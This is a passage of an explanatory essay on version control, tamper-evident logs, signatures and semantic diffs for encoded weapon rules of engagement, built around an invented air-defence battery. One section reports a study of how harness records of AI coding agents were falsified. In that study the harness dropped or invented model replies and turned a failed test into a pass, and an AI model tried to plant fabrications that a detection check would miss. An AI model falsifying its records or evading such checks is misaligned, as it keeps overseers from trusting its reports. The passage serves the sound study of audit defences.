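The record for version 42 describes changes to one file, but what the battery may fire at also depends on its software, models, lists and defaults. The record therefore needs a manifest that lists every such component with its version and hash. The manifest below is also invented, and its hashes are shortened.

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: manifest, Battery 3, 11 March 2026
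component             version      hash
rule_file             42           c41e...
engagement_software   7.3          08ab...
classifier_model      12           f7d2...
class_definitions     5            3b90...
target_list           19           a65c...
protected_site_list   2026-03-09   5e17...
default_settings      7.3          d208...
interpretation_note   4            71fc...
```

The manifest is also a file, so it has its own hash, which identifies the whole configuration. If engineers replace classifier 12 with classifier 13, the rule file's hash stays the same, but one line of the manifest changes and so does the manifest's hash. Headquarters and the battery can compare their manifest hashes, and if these don't match, they compare the manifests line by line to find which component differs.

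The last line is a document for people to read. It explains, for example, whether the software measures the no-fire distance from the drone or from the expected point of interception. The legal adviser's view of 300 metres depends on the answer, so nobody should be able to change the document without leaving a trace. NIST's guide lets organisations put documents under the same control as software and hardware.

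Deciding what belongs in the manifest is harder than computing the hashes. NIST's current inventory control, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces for companies selling cloud services to the US government, requires every component within the system to be listed without double counting, but it doesn't specify where the system ends. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical security agent that mistakes an approved file transfer for a ransomware attack and cuts off a server that customers rely on. Nobody had entered the transfer in the agent's limits. The invented battery could make the same kind of mistake if it received an out-of-date schedule of medical drone flights from another headquarters. The manifest should include that schedule, even though the battery's staff don't maintain it.

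### What armies and carmakers already do

Engineers call this work configuration management, and they were doing it for aircraft and missiles long before anyone proposed encoding rules of engagement. The main industry standard is EIA-649. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61 Rev. A* applied its principles to American military equipment. The latest edition of the department's *Configuration Management Guidance* covers the purchase and upkeep of defence systems throughout their lives, but officials can't cite it as a requirement.

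The discipline starts with identification, which means deciding what to control and giving each item a version. For the battery, this produces the manifest. Change control then routes every alteration through a request, a review and a decision. Status accounting tracks which changes are proposed or approved, and where crews have installed them. From it, headquarters would know that Battery 3 has version 42 while its neighbours still have version 41. In an audit, inspectors compare the equipment with the records.

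NIST's guide divides change control into nine steps. Someone requests a change, and staff record the request and decide whether it needs formal control. If it does, they analyse its effects, test it and submit it to a board for approval. Authorised staff then make the change and verify it before anyone closes the request. The catalogue of controls adds an automatic block on changes until the designated approvals arrive.

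The third step could let a silent edit through, because organisations may exempt some types of change or approve them in advance instead of analysing each one. If an engineering office lists "classifier maintenance" as exempt, a retrained model can reach the battery without any lawyer seeing it. NIST's guide has staff note the exemption on the request, which at least leaves evidence. For encoded rules, a legal adviser should also approve the list of exemptions. A control in NIST's catalogue offers a precedent by giving security and privacy specialists seats on the board, because configuration changes can have side effects that others miss.

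UN Regulation 156 (2021) sets binding conditions for approving road vehicles that accept software updates, and its definition of an update includes a change to configuration parameters. Under a similar definition, lowering the invented battery's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would count as a software update even though no program had changed.

In its original form, the regulation provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, that represents all the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under a particular UN regulation. For each number, the manufacturer must keep an auditable register of the software versions before and after every update, with hashes or similar codes for checking them. An inspector can read the number, or the software versions, through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, which vehicles it is for, the functions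 it may affect, whether it affects anything the authorities approved, and whether anyone sought a new approval. The documents behind the approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of that vehicle type ends.

This comes close to a change record and manifest for encoded rules, but the RXSWIN has to change only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore have different software, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether an update matters. The hash of a manifest, by contrast, changes with every edit, even one its author considers unimportant. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2025), which tracks vehicle regulations, described the proposal as an update to the provisions on these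 numbers.

### Different rules in different theatres

A version number is enough to identify a file for one battery in one place, but records that cover several theatres also have to give the file's theatre and hash. Suppose the invented force also has batteries in a southern theatre, where drones are rarer and the population is denser. Staff there keep the 500-metre distance but lower the confidence to 0.92, and they also name their new file version 42. An order that mentions only "version 42" could then refer to either theatre's file.

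NIST's guide suggests keeping a common baseline and recording each system's deviations from it, with reasons. Reviewers can then see at once what is unusual about the north. But this also creates a new way to make a silent edit. If headquarters lowers the confidence threshold in the baseline, the rules loosen in every theatre without its own value, although nobody there has edited anything. Each theatre's record should therefore contain the full set of resulting values, just as the fourth paragraph of a Sanremo message repeats every rule still in force.

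Combining versions is also risky. Version control programs can merge two files automatically if the edits are on different lines. Suppose one theatre has approval to lower the confidence and another to shorten the distance. The merged file would make both changes, although no commander or lawyer would have considered them together. Programmers accept automatic merges because they can test and fix the result, but a merged rule file needs its own review and authorisation.

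A battery transferring from north to south could load the southern configuration before it leaves and have its manifest checked on arrival. This is similar to a control in NIST's catalogue for staff who travel to risky places, in which the organisation gives them specially configured devices and checks the devices on return.

### Urgent changes

A commander under attack may not have time to complete a form with 18 fields. Suppose a battery commander radios for permission to shorten the no-fire distance at 02:10, during a raid, and the task force commander agrees. The crew makes the change at 02:12, but nobody documents it until 07:30. The record should give 02:12 as the effective time and 07:30 as the record time, and cite the radio recording as the source order. If the clerk enters 02:12 for both, the record will falsely show that the change was documented when it was made.

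NIST's guide allows for changes that can't wait for the normal process and has the board review them as soon as practical afterwards. The reviewers work from whatever is available, including audit records and interviews with the staff who made the change. Kang and colleagues similarly let agents take some high-impact actions that people have authorised in advance, as long as a review follows. If the reviewers decide that an urgent change was wrong, they issue a new version to reverse it and add their finding to the original entry. An urgent change that expires automatically after a short time, such as 12 hours, won't stay in force if the review never takes place.

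The urgency field lets inspectors count how often each unit uses the emergency route. Because that route is faster, it can become the usual one, and a unit that marks most of its changes as urgent has probably stopped following the normal procedure.

Preparing the change in advance avoids much of the conflict between speed and review. Lawyers and commanders can approve a version with a 300-metre distance before anyone needs it, provided it stays inactive until a named officer orders its use. This is the software equivalent of a "retained" rule in the Sanremo scheme. In the raid, the commander would only have to activate it, and the reasons, tests and legal advice would already be on file.

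### Retrained models

Anyone can compare versions 41 and 42 by eye, because they differ in a few short lines. A classifier can contain millions of numbers, and retraining may alter nearly all of them slightly. Comparing them line by line would show that the model had changed, but not which aircraft it now classified differently.

The record for a new model should therefore state why the engineers retrained the model, what data they added or removed, and how the old and new models performed on the same recordings. Totals aren't enough. Suppose the invented battery's engineers replay 10,000 tracks, and each model labels exactly 600 as armed drones with a score of 0.95 or more. The totals would match, but if only 570 tracks are common to both sets, the new model has dropped 30 tracks and added 30 others, and the legal adviser needs to know what the added ones are.

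Even a detailed comparison covers only the aircraft in the recordings. If they include no medical delivery drones, nobody learns how either model treats them. If they include 300, and the new model mistakes none for an armed drone, its true error rate for them could still be as high as about 1%. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials.)

Retraining can also undermine earlier approvals. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to consider whether existing test results still cover a vehicle after an update. The tests for version 42 used classifier 12, and a score of 0.90 from classifier 13 may correspond to a quite different chance of being right. The record for the new model should list every threshold that relied on tests of the old one, and the authorising officer should approve them again.

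That becomes a heavy burden if engineers retrain the model every week to keep up with new drones. The burden is worse for a system that keeps learning in the field, because its configuration changes without anyone issuing a new version. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists documented updates to an AI system's memory or knowledge among the requirements for accountability. For a weapon, it is simpler to switch off learning in the field and release new models at set times.

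Commanders could also approve a range of changes in advance. For example, they might accept any new model that, on a fixed set of recordings, accepts no civilian aircraft that the old model rejected and misses no more armed drones. Engineers could then release most models quickly, and lawyers would examine only those that failed. The recordings would in effect become part of the rule, so they would need a line in the manifest, and engineers would have to keep them out of the training data.

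## Signatures and logs that expose tampering

An investigator can rely on the record for version 42 only if nobody could have rewritten it unnoticed after an accident. Cryptography can expose such rewriting, provided an outside party holds an earlier hash of the log.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the paper laboratory notebook. Scientists fill its numbered, sewn-in pages in order, leaving no blanks, and a notary may stamp it from time to time. Tampering with the notebook therefore tends to leave marks, while tampering with a digital file may leave none. The simplest remedy would be a service that keeps a dated copy of every document, but the service could read the documents, lose them, or certify a false date to help a client. Haber and Stornetta instead had clients send only a hash, which keeps the contents private, and linked the hashes together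 to guard against false dates.

### A chain of hashes

A log can link its entries as Git links versions of a file. In such a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

```
h_n = H( h_(n-1) || record_n )
```

`H` is the hash function, and `||` joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros. The method is safe only if nobody can find two different files with the same hash. The table shows an invented log of four entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters. In the last column, an editor has deleted the civil affairs officer's objection from entry 2 and recomputed everything after it.

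| Entry | Record (invented) | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 41 in force, 500 m | 9c2e | 9c2e |
| 2 | Version 42 approved, 300 m, with one objection | 41d7 | b8f0 |
| 3 | Version 42 loaded | e603 | 17aa |
| 4 | Version 43 restores 500 m | 5b9d | c94e |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes its hash gets b8f0 instead of the logged 41d7. If the editor also updates that hash and all the later ones, only someone who noted 5b9d beforehand can tell that the log has changed. That person cannot tell which entry changed, but someone who also noted 9c2e can tell that the changed entry came after the first.

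Deleting entries from the end takes less work. If the editor deletes entry 4, the other three need no correction, and the log looks as if nobody ever restored the 500-metre distance. The keeper should therefore send the latest hash to someone else after every entry rather than once a month.

Linking also limits when somebody could have made an entry. A forger cannot prepare next month's entry today, because it has to contain the hash of entries that do not exist yet, and cannot slip an entry into last month without altering the hashes that followed. Each entry must therefore have been made between its neighbours, which is a loose bound if the invented battery logs one change a month. Its software could tighten the bound by adding an empty entry every hour. Even then, the chain only shows when a change was logged. For the urgent change during the night raid, it can prove that the entry existed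 by about 07:30, but not that the crew changed the distance at 02:12.

An enemy or intruder may also take over the computer that keeps a battery's log in the field. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for this case. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key. The logging computer uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the original. It repeats this for every entry. An intruder who takes over the computer finds only the current key and cannot work out the earlier ones from it, so any forged replacement for an old entry will carry the wrong code. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

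Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects the entries the computer writes after it is captured, and that no cryptography can prevent an intruder from deleting the log. The trusted computer discovers a deletion only at the next contact, so how often the battery should report depends on how likely it is to be captured. The method needs little bandwidth, since the opening exchange can be sent by courier or read aloud as about 22 digits. Several batteries can also record one another's latest hashes, so that a forger has to alter all of their logs.

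Because the trusted computer can derive every key, it can also forge every entry. The method protects headquarters if a battery is captured, but it does not protect an outside investigator from forgery by headquarters. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) similarly objected that logging schemes built on shared secret keys depend on a trusted server and cannot be verified by the public. Digital signatures avoid this problem because anyone can check a signature without being able to produce one.

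### Checking one entry among a million

To check an early entry in a chain, an investigator has to recompute every hash between that entry and one that the investigator already trusts. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the work. The keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, the root:

```
a = H(record_1)    b = H(record_2)
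c = H(record_3)    d = H(record_4)
ab = H(a || b)     cd = H(c || d)
root = H(ab || cd)
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, the keeper hands over the record and two hashes, `d` and `ab`. The investigator computes `c` from the record, combines it with `d` to get `cd`, combines `ab` with `cd`, and compares the result with the root. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) compares the tree to a tournament in which each player only has to remember a short list of opponents.

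Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is about a million, a proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that for a log of 80 million events, a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present, while their tree needed three kilobytes.

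The keeper must also be able to show that the log has only grown. If two records join the four above, with hashes `e` and `f`, the new root is:

```
ef = H(e || f)
new root = H(old root || ef)
```

An investigator who kept the old root needs only `ef` to confirm that the new log contains the first four records unchanged, a check called a consistency proof. If someone had edited record 2, the log's keeper could not find a value of `ef` that hashes with the old root to produce the new one. Logs of other sizes can need more hashes, at most about 21 for a million records.

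The hypothetical battery might change its rules a few hundred times in its life, which a plain hash chain can handle. The hash tree is more useful for secrecy. Headquarters can show an inspector the record for version 42 and prove that it belongs to the log, while revealing nothing from the other records except hashes.

### One keeper and two histories

A log that one organisation keeps alone offers no protection against that organisation. Haber and Stornetta recognised that a dishonest keeper could prepare a false chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". The keeper can also run two logs. For example, headquarters could show its own commanders a log in which version 42 sets the distance at 300 metres, and show inspectors another in which the distance never falls below 500 metres. Both logs pass every inclusion and consistency check, so the fraud is detected only if a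 commander and an inspector compare root hashes.

A witness makes that comparison whenever the log grows. The keeper sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed, and the witness signs the new root only if the proof is good. The battery loads a rule file only if the file comes with an inclusion proof under a root that enough witnesses have signed. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting histories need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If four must sign, three witnesses would have to cheat, but any two who are out of contact can delay an urgent change.

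Haber and Stornetta also proposed using a document's hash to select witnesses at random from all the users of a time-stamping system. A forger would have to keep altering the document until the hash selected only accomplices. If half the users were corrupt and each stamp needed 80 signatures, that would take about 2^80 attempts, or roughly 10^24. An armed force doesn't have such a large pool of users, so it has to pick a few witnesses whose interests differ from its own.

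Newspapers have served as witnesses too. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the chain's current hash circled in *The New York Times*. Surety would have to replace libraries' copies of the newspaper to rewrite the chain's history without detection.

The best-known system of public logs is Certificate Transparency, whose second version the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specified in RFC 9162 (2021). Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates that vouch for the identity of websites, and an impostor who obtains a certificate for a site can pose as that site. Major browsers now reject public certificates that arrive without signed evidence of logging. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec's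 Thawte business had issued without a request from Google. The logs did not prevent the mistake, but Google found it because it was looking for its own name. A log of rule changes also needs people who check it regularly. RFC 9162 defines inclusion and consistency proofs but leaves open how users should compare the roots they have seen, so witnesses need their own procedure for doing this.

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group has extended the approach from website certificates to signed statements about any product, including software. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks it against a registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt with the inclusion proof, which a device can verify without a network connection. For the invented battery, the policy could require a legal adviser's signature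 on any file that loosens a rule, and the battery could reject files without a receipt. Each industry decides what its statements contain, so armed forces would still have to define the fields of a change record. An issuer can also still sign a false statement, but the log preserves it as evidence against that issuer.

Witnesses handle only hashes, so a secret log can have witnesses outside the force, such as an allied headquarters or a parliamentary inspector. But they can still learn something from the timing of the hashes. If the root changes twelve times in one night, they can infer that somebody is rewriting rules in a hurry, perhaps before an offensive. The force's headquarters can hide this by sending a new root every hour, whether or not the rules have changed.

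### What several officers' signatures add

Witnesses confirm the log's history but not who made a decision. To record that, the invented battery could require signatures from the requester, the legal adviser and the task force commander. Engineers could attach three separate signatures to the record. They could also use a threshold scheme, in which five officers, for example, hold shares of one key and any three can produce a single signature. Threshold signatures are compact and allow for absences, but in many schemes the signature doesn't show which three officers took part. An investigator needs the names, so separate signatures suit a change record better.

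The battery's software also needs a table showing which key belongs to which role, or it might accept a legal adviser's signature as a commander's. Anyone who can edit that table can give any key a commander's signing authority. The table therefore belongs in the manifest, and changes to it need at least as many signatures as changes to the rules.

If the officers signed only the rule file, their signatures on the six lines of version 42 would be valid on any battery and any date. A crew could then load those lines in the southern theatre, or again in June, two months after they expired. To prevent this, the officers should sign the manifest's hash together with the units, area, effective time and expiry from the change record, and the battery should check all of these before it loads the file.

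An intruder who steals one officer's key cannot approve a change that needs three officers' signatures, unless all three keys are on the same server or one clerk can issue replacements for all of them. After a theft, staff have to work out which earlier signatures are still good. If a thief copied the commander's key on Monday and staff cancelled it on Friday, the date inside a signed file doesn't show when it was signed, because the thief can type any date. But if a witness signed a root covering the file before that Monday, the signature is still good, as Bayer and colleagues pointed out for time-stamps in general. Officers have to confirm each later signature individually. If nobody knows when the theft took place, staff have to use the last day they are sure the key was secure as the cutoff.

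A genuine signature from the right officer doesn't prove that the officer knew what they were approving or that the entry is true. The officer may have signed without reading the change, misunderstood it, or been shown something else on the screen. If the stated reason for a change is a drone strike on a fuel depot, and no strike happened, the requester's signature shows only whose key approved the false statement.

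A machine's signature can't show that a log entry is accurate either. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, oppose autonomous weapons but recommend that any such machine sign its event log in tamper-resistant hardware, using a 4096-bit key for RSA, a common signature method. An investigator could then tell which machine wrote an entry, but an entry recording a faulty sensor reading would have an equally valid signature.

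### False entries in an intact log

Kelsey wrote that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message that Travis H. answered on a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). In September 2026, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with AI agents that write software. A program called a harness passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and also writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness falsify what it wrote. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects entries only against later changes.

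Some records were also incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies in which the model called several tools at once, and it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

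Careful reading did not make up for this. The researchers changed one passage in each of 115 records and asked AI models and human volunteers to identify the altered copies.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations, but only by also flagging two in five of the genuine records. A military lawyer reading the invented battery's log would probably be no better at spotting a plausible false entry, and would know less than Gemini about how the software normally writes.

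The researchers had much more success with a second writer, a separate process that the harness could not control. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file that changed. A simple comparison then listed anything that appeared in only one of the two accounts. On 84 new runs, with all comparison rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it did report calls that SWE-agent had really dropped from 15 of them. In an earlier test on five record formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals when it used only the exemptions the team had named beforehand.

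Next, an AI model that knew the rules tried to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. It made 100 attempts over two rounds. None of the 65 with newly written text succeeded. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and the original check missed them all. After the first round, the team repaired the check with one line of code, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

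In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The message log therefore contained the same false result as the record. The program log still held the failed test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The invented battery could apply this with a recorder that its engagement software cannot write to. The recorder would connect where configuration files enter the battery, to capture the hash of the manifest it actually loaded, and at the gun, to capture each shot. If the official log shows version 41 in force at 14:00 but the recorder captured version 42's hash at 13:50, an investigator knows that the log is false or incomplete.

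The experiment gives only indirect support for such a device. Its tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and matching text is easier than matching radar tracks. It also depended on whoever ran the second writer being honest. Dai and colleagues could check this for one set of runs because the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and these matched exactly. A battery's recorder has no outside record to check against unless it regularly sends its hashes to a witness.

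### Proving what a secret record contained

Armed forces can give outsiders hashes of their rules of engagement, though they will not disclose the rules themselves. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a system based on this principle for a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons and permit remote-controlled ones. The two may differ by a single software setting, and inspectors cannot realistically prove that a setting does not exist. The paper therefore proposes checking after an attack that a person ordered it.

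The state would record and keep what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box" at the console, named for its hardware and software being open to scrutiny, would store only the record's hash and the time of the command. Together, the hash and time form a "use-of-force identifier", which inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect on periodic visits. If someone later questioned the attack, the state would produce the record and the inspectors would compare its hash with the one they had collected. The same arrangement would work for change records. Headquarters would keep the entry for version 42, and an outside body would hold its hash.

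*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses secret surveillance orders in US courts, which often forbid technology companies to tell the people affected. In the proposed system, judges, investigators and companies publish commitments, which are codes that fix a document's contents without revealing them. They also publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden document has a certain property and disclose nothing else. The courts can jointly compute national totals without revealing their own figures to one another. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and showed that it could run at the scale of the federal judiciary. A military headquarters might use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a secret no-fire distance is at least 200 metres, or that every loosened rule has an expiry date.

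Neither system can prove anything about an event that nobody recorded. The surveillance system has some protection against such omissions because several institutions handle the same order. If a company commits to having received an order that no judge has committed to issuing, the gap is visible. This protection fails if they all agree to stay silent. Gubrud and Altmann put a second glass box on the weapon to detect each shot. The console sends its identifier to the weapon straight after the command, so a shot without an identifier reveals that somebody fired outside the recorded procedure. This works only for weapons that the state has registered.

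A glass box cannot detect a rule edit the way it detects a shot, because changing a number in a file makes no sound. It could instead store the manifest's hash with every shot. If the hypothetical battery fires under a configuration for which the outside body holds no change record, an inspector can see that the record is missing. This method would not catch an unrecorded change that the force reverses before anyone fires.

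Gubrud and Altmann expected that a thief who broke into the treaty organisation's database would find "only strings of gibberish". That is true for the hash of a long video, which nobody could reproduce by guesswork, but a thief could recover a short record by hashing every possible version until one matched. Suppose the hash covers only the battery's distance and confidence settings. If distance runs from 0 to 2,000 metres in steps of 10 and confidence from 0.50 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, there are 10,050 combinations, which an ordinary computer can hash in under a second. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeping the number with the record, prevents this, as in cryptographic commitments. The same precaution protects the neighbouring hashes in a Merkle tree proof. It does not hide the times in the use-of-force identifiers, from which a thief could learn when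 and how often the state had been fighting.

A state can also refuse to open the record, or report that a fire destroyed it, and an investigator cannot reconstruct the contents from the hash. This hardly matters in Haber and Stornetta's setting, because anyone who wants to rely on a time-stamp must produce the document. A state under investigation, however, may prefer that the document stay unavailable. Gubrud and Altmann write that the state "could be asked to produce the records". This leaves the consequences of a refusal to the treaty and, in other settings, to the courts.

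A force can reduce the problem in advance by depositing an encrypted copy outside its control and dividing the key among several bodies, such as a court, a parliamentary committee and an inspector general, so that any two can open it. Few states would accept this for current rules, but more might for rules that expired several years ago. Zero-knowledge proofs give more limited protection. If headquarters has already proved that the distance was at least 200 metres, investigators can still rely on that fact when it later refuses to disclose the exact figure, but they cannot learn whether the distance was 300 or 500 metres.

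### Records that must last for decades

An inquiry may need the record for version 42 in the 2050s, and by then somebody may have broken the mathematics behind its signatures. A forger could then create a record of an approval that never happened and date it March 2026. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), the US agency that protects classified systems, warned of "trust now, exploit later" attacks, in which an adversary uses a future quantum computer against authentication that people rely on today.

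A broken hash function does even more damage to a log. Haber and Stornetta noted that if criminals break the method a bank uses to authenticate transfers, past transfers remain valid, but a broken hash function casts doubt on every time-stamp issued with it. They proposed renewing the stamps with a stronger method while the old one was still sound. They first described stamping only the old certificate again, an error that Bayer and colleagues corrected a year later. If the weakness lets a forger find two documents with the same hash, the old certificate fits both, and so does any new stamp on that certificate. The custodian therefore has to stamp the document and the certificate together. In the invented case, an archivist in 2027 would hash the full record for version 42, its signatures and its old proofs together with a new function and have witnesses sign the result. If the old methods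 fail in 2035, the record remains good evidence because it existed in that exact form when nobody could have forged it.

Hashes of secret records are difficult to renew. Renewal requires the document, so an outside body that holds only the old hash cannot do it. The state has to compute a new hash and hand it over, and the outside body cannot immediately tell whether it belongs to the same record. When the state eventually opens the record, inspectors should check it against both hashes, which would reveal whether the state had handed over a false one.

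Renewal also depends on knowing that the old method was still secure at the time, and recent events have made that harder to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, independently of the other, had discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both were testing unreleased AI models at the time. According to the companies, the flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST has issued, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned before. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that on 3 December an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)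 had confirmed that a discovery affecting algorithms in current use was new and valid.

Neither the companies nor the British official named the algorithms, and the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. An archivist therefore cannot tell whether the signatures on a particular record are at risk, or how long anyone has been able to forge them. An adversary may have found the same weakness earlier and kept it secret. Stamps renewed after the weakness becomes widely known will be weaker evidence than those renewed before, so the sensible course is to renew everything now under the post-quantum standards, without waiting for details, starting with records that have no outside witness.

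Records in an archive are easier to protect than equipment in the field. A battery checks signatures with a key and a method that its manufacturer may have built into the hardware, and tamper-proof hardware may also be impossible to update. Englert and colleagues, for example, recommended a fixed RSA key in 2014, but a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems to list the signature methods their equipment depends on and to plan replacements, including new hardware where necessary. Under rules the agency had described in October, new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older equipment that cannot should be out of service by 2030.

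A signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers may still be insecure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one such scheme. No production system was at risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and that outsiders can easily verify this kind of attack by running the code and checking whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice.

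A cautious force would put two signatures based on different branches of mathematics on each change record and have the battery accept the record only if both are valid. One could use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security rests on hash functions, which the log already depends on. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older method, and would take about 26 seconds to send over a radio link at 2,400 bits per second. That is tolerable for a rule file that changes a few times a month, but a commander who needed a change while under attack would notice the delay.

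The force should also expect to change methods again. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to and that their approach has to keep pace. A battery that can switch methods needs a setting that lists the ones it accepts. If the list still includes the old method, a forger can use that instead of the new one. An edit to this setting could let an enemy approve any rule file, so the setting belongs in the manifest, and changing it should require the same signatures as loosening a rule.

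## Showing changes so that lawyers and commanders understand them

The officers who sign version 42 are responsible for everything it newly permits, so they need to see its effects before they sign. Programmers usually review a change with a text diff, which shows the lines that differ between two versions of a file. In the diff below, for the invented battery, a minus sign marks each old line and a plus sign marks its replacement.

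```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: text diff, version 41 to version 42
- version:             41
+ version:             42
  target_classes:      [armed_drone]
- min_confidence:      0.95
+ min_confidence:      0.90
  protected_sites:     protected_site_list
- min_distance_m:      500
+ min_distance_m:      300
  human_confirmation:  every_shot
```

A text diff is exact, and anyone with both files can reproduce it, but the reader has to know what each setting does. Lowering `min_confidence` loosens the rules, whereas lowering a setting called `max_range_m` would tighten them. The two edits look alike in a diff.

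A plain-language notice puts the same change into sentences:

> **Invented notice: Battery 3, version 42**
>
> This change LOOSENS the rules in two ways. The battery may now offer its operator a track labelled "armed drone" if the classifier's score is at least 0.90 (previously 0.95) and the nearest listed protected site is at least 300 metres away (previously 500 metres). A person must still confirm every shot. The change is in force from 06:00 UTC on 11 March 2026 to 06:00 UTC on 10 April 2026.

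The notice is easier to read, but it still describes the settings one at a time. A behavioural diff displays the situations in which the two versions would decide differently:

| Track labelled "armed drone" (invented) | Version 41 | Version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.92, nearest site 800 m away | Hold fire | Offer to operator |
| Score 0.97, nearest site 350 m away | Hold fire | Offer to operator |
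| Score 0.91, nearest site 310 m away | Hold fire | Offer to operator |

In the last row, the identification is doubtful and a protected site is close by. Only the behavioural diff shows that combination. A commander might accept the other two rows but reject this one, because a mistake here is more likely and more harmful.

### A reordering that looks harmless

Some programs read a list of rules from the top and apply the first one that fits. Suppose the invented battery's programmers have rewritten its file in that form and added a self-defence rule. An engineer then moves one line:

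```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: the first rule that fits decides
  bird or aircraft                             -> hold fire
- unidentified                                 -> hold fire
  heading for the battery, under 2 km away     -> offer to operator
+ unidentified                                 -> hold fire
  armed drone, score >= 0.95, site >= 500 m    -> offer to operator
  anything else                                -> hold fire
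```

The line about unidentified tracks still ends in "hold fire". But an unidentified track that is 1.5 kilometres away and heading for the battery now fits the self-defence rule first, so the operator receives it as a target. The track could be a light aircraft that the classifier failed to recognise. This edit looks milder than version 42 as text, but it allows the battery to engage a class of aircraft that it could not engage before.

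A careful reader can work this out from a list of five rules, but probably not from a list of two hundred. A behavioural diff would show it in one line: "Newly offered to operator: unidentified tracks heading for the battery, under 2 km away."

Conversely, an editor can rewrite half a file without changing what it permits. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (2014) argued that engineers need to see the effects of an edit as well as the edit itself, and used the term "diff witness" for a concrete case that one version allows and the other does not. In one of its examples, engineers amend a model of a company so that no employee can have more than two tasks. The witness is a company in which an employee has more than two tasks, which only the old model allows.

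### Computing the differences

There are far too many possible tracks to test one by one. Software can instead turn each version into a logical formula that is true for exactly those tracks the battery may offer to its operator. With `s` for the classifier's score and `d` for the distance in metres to the nearest listed site, the invented versions become:

```
V41 = armed_drone AND s >= 0.95 AND d >= 500
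V42 = armed_drone AND s >= 0.90 AND d >= 300

newly allowed   = V42 AND NOT V41
newly forbidden = V41 AND NOT V42
```

Writing the formula forces someone to decide whether exactly 500 metres is far enough. Here it is.

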